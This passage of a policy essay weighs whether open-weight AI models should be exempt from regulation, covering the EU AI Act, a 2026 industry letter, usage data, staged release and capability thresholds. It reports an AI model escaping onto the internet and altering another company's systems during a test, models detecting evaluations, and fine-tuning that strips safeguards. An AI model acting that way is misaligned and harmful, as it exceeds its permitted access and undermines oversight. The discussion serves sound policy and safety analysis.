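2. Is it on the market or in service? Sharing a model freely wouldn't count unless the developer did so commercially or intended the model for a high-risk system.
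3. Is it meant for a high-risk system? If so, the full duties of Article 28b would apply. Other models on the market would have to meet only general principles, such as safety, privacy and fairness, on a best-efforts basis.

Regulators would judge a developer's intentions from the circumstances, including what it had said about the model, its contracts with downstream companies and its financial interest in the release. A company that built an open model into a high-risk product would have to obtain the necessary documentation itself. Stability AI argued that open developers shouldn't have to support companies whose use of the model they can't control and whose products bring them no benefit.

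The scheme would have protected volunteers but made their models harder for some people to use, because high-risk systems could use only models that met the full duties. A company building recruitment software on a volunteer's model, for example, would have needed documents that the volunteer had no duty to write, and might have had to choose a different model. The scheme also did little about people who download a model to misuse it, because they don't put a regulated product on the market.

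Legislators adopted only part of this approach, since the heaviest duties in the final Act depend on a model's capabilities rather than its intended use.

### The July 2026 letter

By 2026 much larger companies were making the case for open models, and the focus had moved to the United States. The Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published an open letter in favour of open weights on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it.

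Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the input argument, that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one themselves, and can use a cheap specialised model when they don't need the most capable one. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories argue that open models help defenders against cyberattacks too. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of the weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but don't think these justify a ban.

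They make several requests of policymakers:

- more access to computing power for start-ups and researchers;
- investment in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation;
- no "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas";
- targeted action against unlawful copying of closed models, without sweeping limits on distillation.

The list had grown to more than 270 signatories by 3 August. OpenAI and Google joined soon after publication and Amazon joined later, but Microsoft's updated list doesn't include Anthropic. EleutherAI, one of the research groups from the 2023 dispute, also signed.

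Many signatories would make money from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's products. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* adds that Meta and Mistral publish weights and that the venture capital firms invest in start-ups that can't afford the best closed models. Other signatories, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, host open models for customers. None of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI and Google do, though both have published open-weight models.

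These interests limit what lawmakers can infer from the number of signatures, but they don't make the argument wrong. The letter gives no example of a release that a signatory would cancel because of a legal duty. It is mainly a case against bans and early restrictions, and a company could sign it without objecting to a copyright policy or a summary of training data.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted much of the input argument in his reply three days later. ComplexDiscovery reports that he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights expand access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed about security and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

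### How much people build on open models

Hugging Face's download counts are the most common measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open language models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of these and Meta's Llama models for 476 million. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on modest hardware.

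Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees adds one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records to remove duplicates, which makes its counts more precise, but they still don't show what people did with the files.

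Derivatives are better evidence that people build on a model. Lambert and Brand counted fine-tuned and adapted versions whose makers had named the original, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. In February 2026 Qwen was the base for 69 per cent of new derivatives and Llama for 11 per cent. Many derivatives are probably experiments that few people use, so these shares show which models developers choose to build on but don't measure how valuable the results are.

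Companies that route requests to many different models can measure actual use in tokens. *State of AI, 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) covers 3.1 quadrillion tokens from one such company. Vercel, which runs a similar gateway, reports its figures up to July in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives the August figure. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) summarises an index of business use published by the data company Databricks.

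| Service | Open-weight share of tokens, earlier | Open-weight share of tokens, later | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 31% (December 2025) | 78% (late November 2026) | Just over 25% (2026) |
| Vercel | 11% (April 2026) | 56% (August 2026) | Nearly 9% (July 2026) |
| Databricks | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) | Not given |

All three services recorded a rapid rise, but the levels differ greatly, and none represents the whole market. Their customers are mostly developers and businesses, and the figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. Automated agents also inflate the token counts because they reread long files at every step. On OpenRouter, the average agent request in October contained about 24 times as many tokens as the average human one.

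In July, open-weight models handled 36 per cent of Vercel's tokens but accounted for only about 9 per cent of spending, because the average token from a closed model cost nearly six times as much. Some of this price difference comes from differences in quality and in the kind of work. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared models of the same measured intelligence and still found open ones about 90 per cent cheaper.

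Low prices alone didn't win many customers at first. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter's data, found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Customers paid for closed models for valuable work and used open ones for large volumes of lower-value work. OpenRouter attributes the later surge partly to open-weight models becoming good enough to run agents. Cheap models seem to create most of their value once they are also good, so a duty that delayed the best open releases would matter more than one that stopped many weak ones.

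### Research that needs the weights

Scientists have also moved towards open models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and used trained classifiers to identify about 157,000 whose authors had used a language model in their research rather than only mentioning one. In the first half of 2026, 44 per cent of the papers that used a single family of models used an open-weight one. The share that used OpenAI's GPT models was also 44 per cent, down from 81 per cent in 2023.

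Many of these researchers may not have needed the weights. A sociologist who uses Qwen to sort interview answers could send the same questions to a closed model, and may have chosen Qwen for its price or its ability in Chinese. Dunivin found that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model, and that Chinese models made up about 60 per cent of open-weight use in single-family papers. Dunivin therefore warns against reading the increase as a general turn towards open science.

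Other research is impossible without access to the model itself. EleutherAI's Pythia consists of 16 language models with 154 saved checkpoints each, trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers can compare a model at different points in its training, or a small model with a large one, and know that the data didn't cause the difference. They have used Pythia to study how models memorise text and how bias in the data affects their output. The coalition also describes cases in which outsiders ran open models and cleared up misunderstandings about the models' reported test results. With a closed model, researchers depend on the access the company provides, and the company may withdraw the version they tested.

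### What open models are worth

The 2023 coalition cited a study, published by the European Commission, that estimates that open-source software contributes €65 billion to €95 billion a year to EU GDP. The coalition doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, and it covers software in general, not AI models. Applying it to models is risky, partly because users of open-source software can improve the shared code directly, while people who fine-tune a model, as Jamison and Yu point out, mostly contribute indirectly, by helping its developer improve the next one.

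Economists who try to value free software usually have no market price to work with, but Nagle and Yue could compare open models with closed ones that do have a price. They used OpenRouter's data on prices and use, together with benchmark scores, to find cases in which customers had chosen a closed model although a cheaper open one scored better. They calculated that switching in those cases would have saved customers $104 million to $146 million for 2025 on OpenRouter alone, or 57 to 80 per cent of all spending on the platform.

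OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market, so Nagle and Yue scaled the result up using outside estimates of total spending. Their preferred estimate is $24.8 billion a year, based on a market of $35.1 billion, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. This assumes that other customers behave like OpenRouter's and that only price and benchmark scores matter. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as trust or the cost of switching. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which signed the July 2026 letter.

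The $24.8 billion is a saving that customers could have made but didn't. To estimate the benefit customers already had from open models, Nagle and Yue reversed the calculation, moving customers from open models to closed ones, and got $350 million to $1.23 billion. This smaller range is the better guide to what users would have lost in 2025 if open models had disappeared.

That figure is still probably too low. It leaves out fine-tuned models, models run on people's own machines, and anything other developers learned from open releases. It also assumes that closed models would have cost the same without open competitors, when their owners might have charged more. And use has grown enormously since 2025. But multiplying today's open-model tokens by the price of closed ones would give too high a figure, because many customers would have bought far fewer tokens at that price. *Beyond the Binary*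 (2026) is sympathetic to open models but concedes that evidence of their economic impact "remains limited".

### What would exist without them

Measuring the loss from a chilling effect would require knowing what people would have built if a particular model had never been released. Counts of downloads, derivatives or tokens don't show this. Without the model, some developers would have paid for a closed one, some would have used a different open one, and some would have built nothing.

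Llama's decline suggests that users can often switch models. In January 2025 Meta's models handled 37 per cent of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's monthly top ten, according to Lambert and Brand. A year later their share was zero, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi together had 58 per cent. If Meta had withheld a model during that year, many of its users would probably have moved to a slightly worse or more expensive one. They would have lost the difference in quality or price between the two models, which is much less than the full value of what they built.

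That reasoning fails if a rule affects all the substitutes at once, or if a model has no close substitute, as with Pythia or a model for a language that large companies neglect. The coalition mentions European institutions that have published models for Basque, Spanish, French and the Nordic languages. These models have far fewer downloads than Qwen, but losing one could matter more to the people who depend on it. Usage figures are therefore a poor guide to which releases most need protection.

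### Are small developers a cover for large ones?

Critics can point out that large companies benefit from an argument about volunteers. The 2023 papers were about research collectives, but the most downloaded models come from Alibaba and Meta, which can afford a compliance department. If the problem is small groups' lack of staff and money, lawmakers could exempt them and leave the duties on everyone else. The coalition came close to accepting this when it proposed heavier duties for commercial models and those above a threshold.

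Supporters of a wider exemption can reply that small developers depend on large companies' releases. Qwen and Llama were the base for 80 per cent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted. If Alibaba and Meta stopped publishing, an exemption for start-ups wouldn't replace the models those start-ups build on. The 80 per cent figure somewhat overstates this dependence, because they counted only derivatives of the prominent models they tracked. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers a wider range of models. In one of its rankings, where image tools feature strongly, unaffiliated users account for 38.7 per cent and American developers for 27.5 per cent.

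One weakness in this reply is that large companies, not the small developers who would find the duties hardest to afford, publish most of the models that others build on. The argument is strongest for a developer that is both small and widely built on, as EleutherAI was when volunteers ran it and its models were among the few that outsiders could study. For a company like Meta, the paperwork would cost a tiny amount compared with training a large model. Fear of fines or lawsuits over other people's conduct, or doubts about whether openness is profitable, would more plausibly deter such a company, and an exemption from documentation would do little about either.

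### Exemption or subsidy

If open models benefit many people who don't pay for them, economists would normally suggest a subsidy. Governments could pay for computing time, datasets and legal help while keeping the legal duties. Open developers can hardly object to public support in principle, since EleutherAI relied on computing grants and BigScience, a project with more than 1,200 researchers, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The signatories of the July 2026 letter also asked for more computing power and shared datasets.

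An exemption is an odd form of subsidy because its value depends on how much compliance would have cost. It is worth most to developers whose models would need the most testing, which may well be the models the public most wants tested. A grant, by contrast, can fund a Basque language model or a research suite without excusing anyone from a safety check.

Subsidies have their own drawbacks. Somebody has to choose who gets them, and a volunteer group without a legal entity, as EleutherAI once was, may not be able to apply. Subsidized computing time doesn't pay for a lawyer, and a grant doesn't settle whether a researcher's upload counts as commercial activity. An exemption automatically protects even people no funding body has heard of. It therefore makes sense for duties that are expensive for small developers but give regulators little information. Where a duty produces information the public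 needs, the same argument supports paying developers to carry it out.

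## The case that open release creates risks nobody monitors

Once developers publish a model's weights, they cannot change the copies that other people hold, watch how people use them or shut them down, as they could with a closed model. Opponents of an exemption conclude that the law should require at least as much care before an open release as before a closed one, because mistakes in an open model are much harder to correct.

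Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, made this case while the EU was still negotiating its exemption. Harris, who used to work at Meta, calls open-weight models "unsecured" and began by looking for rules specifically for them. He found that nearly all the rules he could think of made sense for closed models too, and that the only difference was that closed developers could comply more easily. Harris thinks open developers' difficulty in complying comes from the nature of open models and wants the rules to apply anyway, while supporters of an exemption see that difficulty as a reason to drop a rule.

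### After the weights are public

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show that open release is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August 2025 and people have since downloaded them more than three million times a month.

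Repositories can still take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, removal puts off many casual users, but a determined person can usually find another copy. Harris gives the example of GPT-4chan, whose creator trained one of EleutherAI's models to write hate speech in the style of the forum 4chan. Hugging Face removed it, but only after more than 1,500 downloads, and it remained available elsewhere.

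Anyone with the weights can also run the model without the filters that a closed service adds, and can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning would defeat any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them slower and more expensive. One of Harris's students took 15 minutes to install a version of Llama 2 without safeguards on a laptop. The model answered questions about violence, though not always coherently.

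When people run a model on their own machines, the developer has no record of what they do with it. A company that keeps its model closed can link hundreds of requests to one account, limit how many that account makes, and inspect the data customers use for fine-tuning. Without records, researchers find it hard to study how people use open models, so a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

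However, many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can see the requests even though the original developer can't. The monitoring gap is mainly in private copies, which someone planning a crime would probably prefer. Private copies can be cheap to run. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it cost about $4 an hour to rent.

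If someone finds a flaw in an open model, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Users of ordinary software often neglect updates too, but those updates usually benefit them. Seger and colleagues point out that a safety update to a model often removes something it could do. People who use an image generator to make nude art may therefore keep the old version, as may people who use it to harm others.

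This is one reason Seger and colleagues doubt that openness protects AI models as well as it protects software. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because programmers can usually fix it completely and send the fix out automatically. A flaw in a model is harder to locate and rarely has a complete fix. The researchers call their conclusion tentative because the balance between attackers and defenders varies from model to model.

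### Misuse and accidents

Some people remove safeguards deliberately. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people who make this material already break the law, so they are unlikely to obey a licence that forbids it.

Other people weaken safeguards by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research showing that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the new training data is harmless. A company that trains a model on its customer-service records, for example, could make it more likely to help with dangerous requests. *Beyond the Binary* warns that standard tests often miss this damage, so the company may not know about it.

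Deliberate misuse and accidents call for different precautions. To prepare for deliberate misuse, a developer has to find out what the model could do after someone retrains it to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends assessing this worst case, because tests of the original model could miss it. To help honest users avoid accidents, the developer can warn them which kinds of fine-tuning weaken the safeguards and give them tests to repeat afterwards, but this wouldn't stop a criminal.

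The EU's exemption matters more for accidents than its critics usually acknowledge, because a small company might read the general description that open developers must publish and still not learn that fine-tuning could undo the safeguards.

### Why testing matters more before an open release

Testing a model before release can prevent more harm when the release cannot be reversed. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that causes €1 million of harm a month and takes two months to discover. If the model is closed, the developer then fixes it for everyone, so the total harm is €2 million. If the weights are public, half the harm might stop when some users install the fix, while the rest continues for another two years, adding €12 million for a total of €14 million. A test sure to catch the flaw before release would therefore prevent an expected €200,000 of harm if the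 model is closed and €1.4 million if its weights are public.

Given the 10 per cent chance, a test that would find the flaw before release saves an average of €200,000 for the closed model and €1.4 million for the open one. A test costing €300,000 would therefore be worth running only for the open model. Openness might help outsiders find the flaw sooner, which would reduce the harm in the first two months, but it wouldn't make anyone install the fix.

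Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also concludes that irreversibility makes every precaution before release more important. But Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who warns that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Harris wants to pause open releases until developers can show that others can't easily remove the safety features. If Krueger is right, that pause could amount to a ban. Seger and colleagues make a more achievable request, that developers rigorously assess the risks and not publish, "at least not initially", if the risks outweigh the benefits.

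Harris supports thresholds, but some of the ones he proposed are very low. A model would count as higher-risk if it met any one of several criteria, including a training cost above $100,000. Llama 2 7B took a tenth of the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, so on Seger and colleagues' estimate it cost roughly $170,000 to $340,000 to train. It would have counted as higher-risk, even though its training compute is below the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The case for strict duties is much weaker for a model like this, which can do little harm even without its safeguards.

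The AI Act requires testing only for systemic-risk models, whether open or closed. The argument that open models need more testing is therefore a reason to worry about dangerous models that the systemic-risk rules miss, but a weak reason to oppose the exemption.

This argument applies more directly to the United States. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) criticises the Trump administration for apparently leaving open-weight models out of its voluntary safety reviews. He describes an incident in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test that an outside testing company had misconfigured. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting that version skip the testing because its weights would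 be open.

Some people object that safeguards on open models are pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that safeguards can fail on closed models too, and that the possibility of failure is no reason to leave them out. His reply works well for accidents like the one with Muse Spark, since most users have no reason to remove a safeguard that prevents such accidents. It works less well for people who intend harm. To guard against them, the developer has to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or not publish the weights.

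### Harm the developer doesn't pay for

Even when a test is worthwhile for society, the developer may have little reason to pay for it. In the example above, the €300,000 test prevents an average of €1.4 million of harm. If the developer expects to bear 5 per cent of that harm, through lawsuits or damage to its reputation, the test saves it only about €70,000. Economists call the harm that falls on others a negative externality, and a developer that ignores this harm will take too little care.

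Closed developers have the same incentive, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI developers bear only part of the potential consequences of the risks. But the incentive is probably stronger for open developers, because harm from their models often comes through strangers who have modified them. Casper and colleagues note that long chains of modification make it harder to decide who is responsible.

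Open developers can reply that most of the benefits also go to other people, but that doesn't make a worthwhile test less worthwhile.

Harris would make developers liable for harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and give some of the liability to companies that host models. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, also rejects the idea that giving a model away should protect its developer from lawsuits. He compares this idea to charitable immunity, a discredited legal theory that shielded charities from paying for harm they caused. He thinks people who donate code or models still have a duty to take care.

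Developers of open models would have to pay for harm under strict liability even if they had been careful, whereas under negligence they would pay only if they had failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) favors negligence, partly because that rule takes more account of the benefits to other people.

But lawsuits are a slow and unreliable way to make developers careful. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that victims know much less about a model than its developers, so they may struggle to prove who was careless. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that people tend to sue whoever is most likely to pay compensation, who may not be the most responsible. A victim might sue a famous developer rather than the anonymous person who removed the safeguards.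 Ramakrishnan also warns that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. He therefore wants the government or independent experts to check that developers investigate and reduce the risks, instead of relying on lawsuits alone.

### Closed models fail and leak too

Defenders of open models can point out that closed models are far from secure. In tests reported in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The paper also notes that doing this to an open model is much cheaper and that nobody can reverse it. The developer of a closed model can at least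 block the attack once it finds out.

Open models can also make closed ones less secure. Seger and colleagues describe research that used the weights of two open models to develop attacks that also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is another harm that the developer of an open model doesn't bear.

Closed developers can also lose control of their weights. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and the weights were on the public internet a week later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but warned that data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief could get a more capable model than any the public can download, and would have no reputation to protect. The risk of theft is a strong reason to guard closed weights,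 but it doesn't make publishing weights harmless.

### Does safety depend on the model?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, question the assumption that developers can make a model safe by changing the model itself. A phishing email can look like any other email, and the harmful part is often the page it links to, which the model has no access to. Developers could rule out phishing emails only by making the model refuse to write any emails. They would rather rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They argue that if most defences have to be outside the model, it may not matter much whether its weights are public.

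Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some precautions work best in the model and others elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept some exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user does with it. Their phishing example also assumes that a person carries out the rest of the attack. Muse Spark altered another company's systems by itself, so the model's own behaviour was a large part of the problem.

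Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that closed models have an advantage in monitoring. Misuse is easier to recognise from hundreds of requests, or from the attack that followed, than from each request as it arrives. But companies had published so little about their monitoring that nobody outside could tell how well it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

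This would close much of the gap without putting an impossible duty on the original developer. It also fits the principle in Barrett, Newman and colleagues' *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) of assigning each task to the organisations with the information and ability to do it. The developer can test a model before publishing it, and a hosting company can monitor its customers. But if someone runs the model on their own computer, neither can see what that person does with it.

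## The case for tying duties to capability or to full openness

The term "open models" covers very different systems. *Beyond the Binary* notes that among the ten text generators most downloaded from Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others. Some people therefore oppose both imposing the same duties on all open models and exempting them all. One group would base duties on what a model can do, whether or not its weights are public. Another would reserve lighter duties for developers who publish enough for outsiders to study how they made the model.

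### Releasing a model in tiers and stages

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer could then make a "safety case", an argument that supports specific claims about the model with evidence. Most models would probably stay free to download. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. The Centre accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

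At present each company decides for itself how cautious to be, and one company's caution achieves little if a rival publishes a similar model. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The same year, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps people make weapons, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous.

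Developers can also open a model gradually. In their Berkeley risk-management profile, Barrett and colleagues advise developers to start with controlled access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. This advice is part of their guidance on deactivating faulty systems, which a developer can do only while nobody else has a copy. They also want testers to check before publication whether fine-tuning would undo the model's safety training. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a similar sequence, with time for further safety training between controlled access and the release of the weights.

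A trial like this could catch a fault such as GPT-4o's flattery, which shows up in ordinary use. It is much less useful for predicting deliberate misuse, because anyone who plans to strip out the safeguards can wait for the weights. Weights given only to selected researchers can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did within a week. A sandbox avoids that risk, but somebody has to pay to run it, and researchers can do less with the model.

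### Testing against the closed frontier

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, proposed a way to decide how much testing an open model needs. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, compare the model with the best closed ones:

- A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
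- A model that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
- A model well below them needs only simplified tests, with the community and industry governing themselves.

The results then place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The zones also depend on how well society can cope, so a model that is too dangerous to release today might be acceptable once defenders have prepared for it.

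Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights after completing its safety tests. A month later, Anthropic called the model a major cyberattack risk. The two companies are competitors, so neither is a neutral judge, but the case shows that staging only gives defenders time before the weights become public.

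Comparing open models with closed ones is a sensible way to direct testers' time but a poor guarantee of safety. If closed models improve quickly, an open model can fall "well below" them without becoming any less useful to an attacker. Tse and colleagues partly address this by setting "red lines", outcomes that are unacceptable however good other models are. They also warn that a series of releases can create a large risk even if each adds only a little.

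Some advocates of capability-based duties want dangerous-capability thresholds to be lower for open models than for closed ones. Suppose that a model without safeguards can complete 40 per cent of a set of cyberattack tasks, and that a closed service blocks nine attempts in ten. An attacker would complete about 4 per cent of the tasks through the service, but 40 per cent by running the weights directly. If the law allowed a success rate of up to 10 per cent, the developer could sell access to the model but couldn't publish its weights.

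"The same rules for open and closed models" can mean the same limit on capability, which both versions of a model would pass or fail together, or the same limit on risk, which the open version would usually fail first. How much sooner it would fail depends on how well the closed version's safeguards work. If the closed service stopped only half the attempts, an attacker would complete 20 per cent of the tasks, and neither version would pass.

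### From waiting for evidence to mandatory tests

The US government once planned to gather evidence before deciding whether to restrict open models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended no immediate restrictions on open weights because it thought the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It wanted officials to collect evidence, assess it against agreed warning signs, and act if the risks grew.

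President Biden had commissioned this advice in an executive order that also required developers of advanced models to report to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and that July, *Beyond the Binary* found no enforceable US framework for open-weight models. The government had followed the advice not to restrict them but had given up one of its main ways of collecting the evidence.

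On 27 July 2026, Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply to the industry's open letter. Amodei opposed the ban on Chinese open-weight models that US officials were considering. He argued that it would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment problems (behaviour the developer didn't intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be fully exempt.

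Amodei also disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He worried that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to build. He wanted tests to settle such questions, including whether open release adds risk at all.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation on the most advanced models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

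- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one.
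- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block a release matters most to open developers, since they can't take back a published model. But the waiting period suits them badly. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new model in research on future models. If it published the weights, any other lab could use the model for that research immediately.

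A leaked Anthropic draft from October would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Very few open models are likely to come near that level. To judge whether one does, officials would have to predict what strangers will do with modified copies, which is much harder than predicting what a company will do with its own service.

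Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could gain from rules that slow open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". The exemptions would protect many start-ups, but not the developers of the best open models, who compete most directly with Anthropic and whose models many start-ups build on. Having public agencies or licensed testers examine the models would help, as long as the companies don't also write the thresholds.

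Members of Congress have since drafted similar rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and set safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards.

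Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, anyone will be able to download a model as capable of cyberattacks as today's best closed models long before those measures apply.

### Compute or measured capability

Any such law has to define which models are capable enough for the duties to apply. Training compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator doesn't have to run any tests. But it becomes less accurate over time. If developers need *g* times less compute each year to reach the same capability, then after *t* years they need

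C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

Suppose that training a model with a given capability takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP today, and that the compute required falls by a factor of *g* = 3 each year. In two years it will take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, although the model will be just as dangerous. Distillation can bring a model below the threshold sooner. The threshold also covers older models that are no longer among the most advanced, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

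Developers might also design their training to stay below the threshold. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, compare this kind of behaviour with Chrysler's design of a 2001 car, whose wheel spacing qualified it as a "light truck" with looser requirements under American environmental rules. They found little documented evidence of companies getting around the AI Act this way, but the Act was still new.

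Measuring capability directly avoids these problems but introduces others. A test can miss a dangerous ability because the testers didn't know how to bring it out. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, which only examine a model's outputs for given inputs, set a lower bound on the worst it could do. Someone who fine-tunes the model may bring out more capability. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. A developer could therefore run the tests honestly, pass them, and still publish a dangerous model.

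Tests can also exaggerate danger. A model might answer exam questions about viruses without being able to guide a beginner through laboratory work, and the ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Experts don't always agree on what to measure. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies focused on specialised design tools and found that these couldn't produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation examined general-purpose language models and warned that these were rapidly approaching expert level in biology. Both thought making a weapon still took considerable expertise, but a regulator who followed RAND would probably set a lower threshold.

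Tying duties to capability also poses a practical problem, because a developer learns what a model can do only after paying to train it, and a small developer may have to pay for tests just to show that it is exempt. The simplest answer is to use a compute threshold to decide which models to test, and to let the regulator review any model below it that looks unusually capable. The AI Act already works roughly like this.

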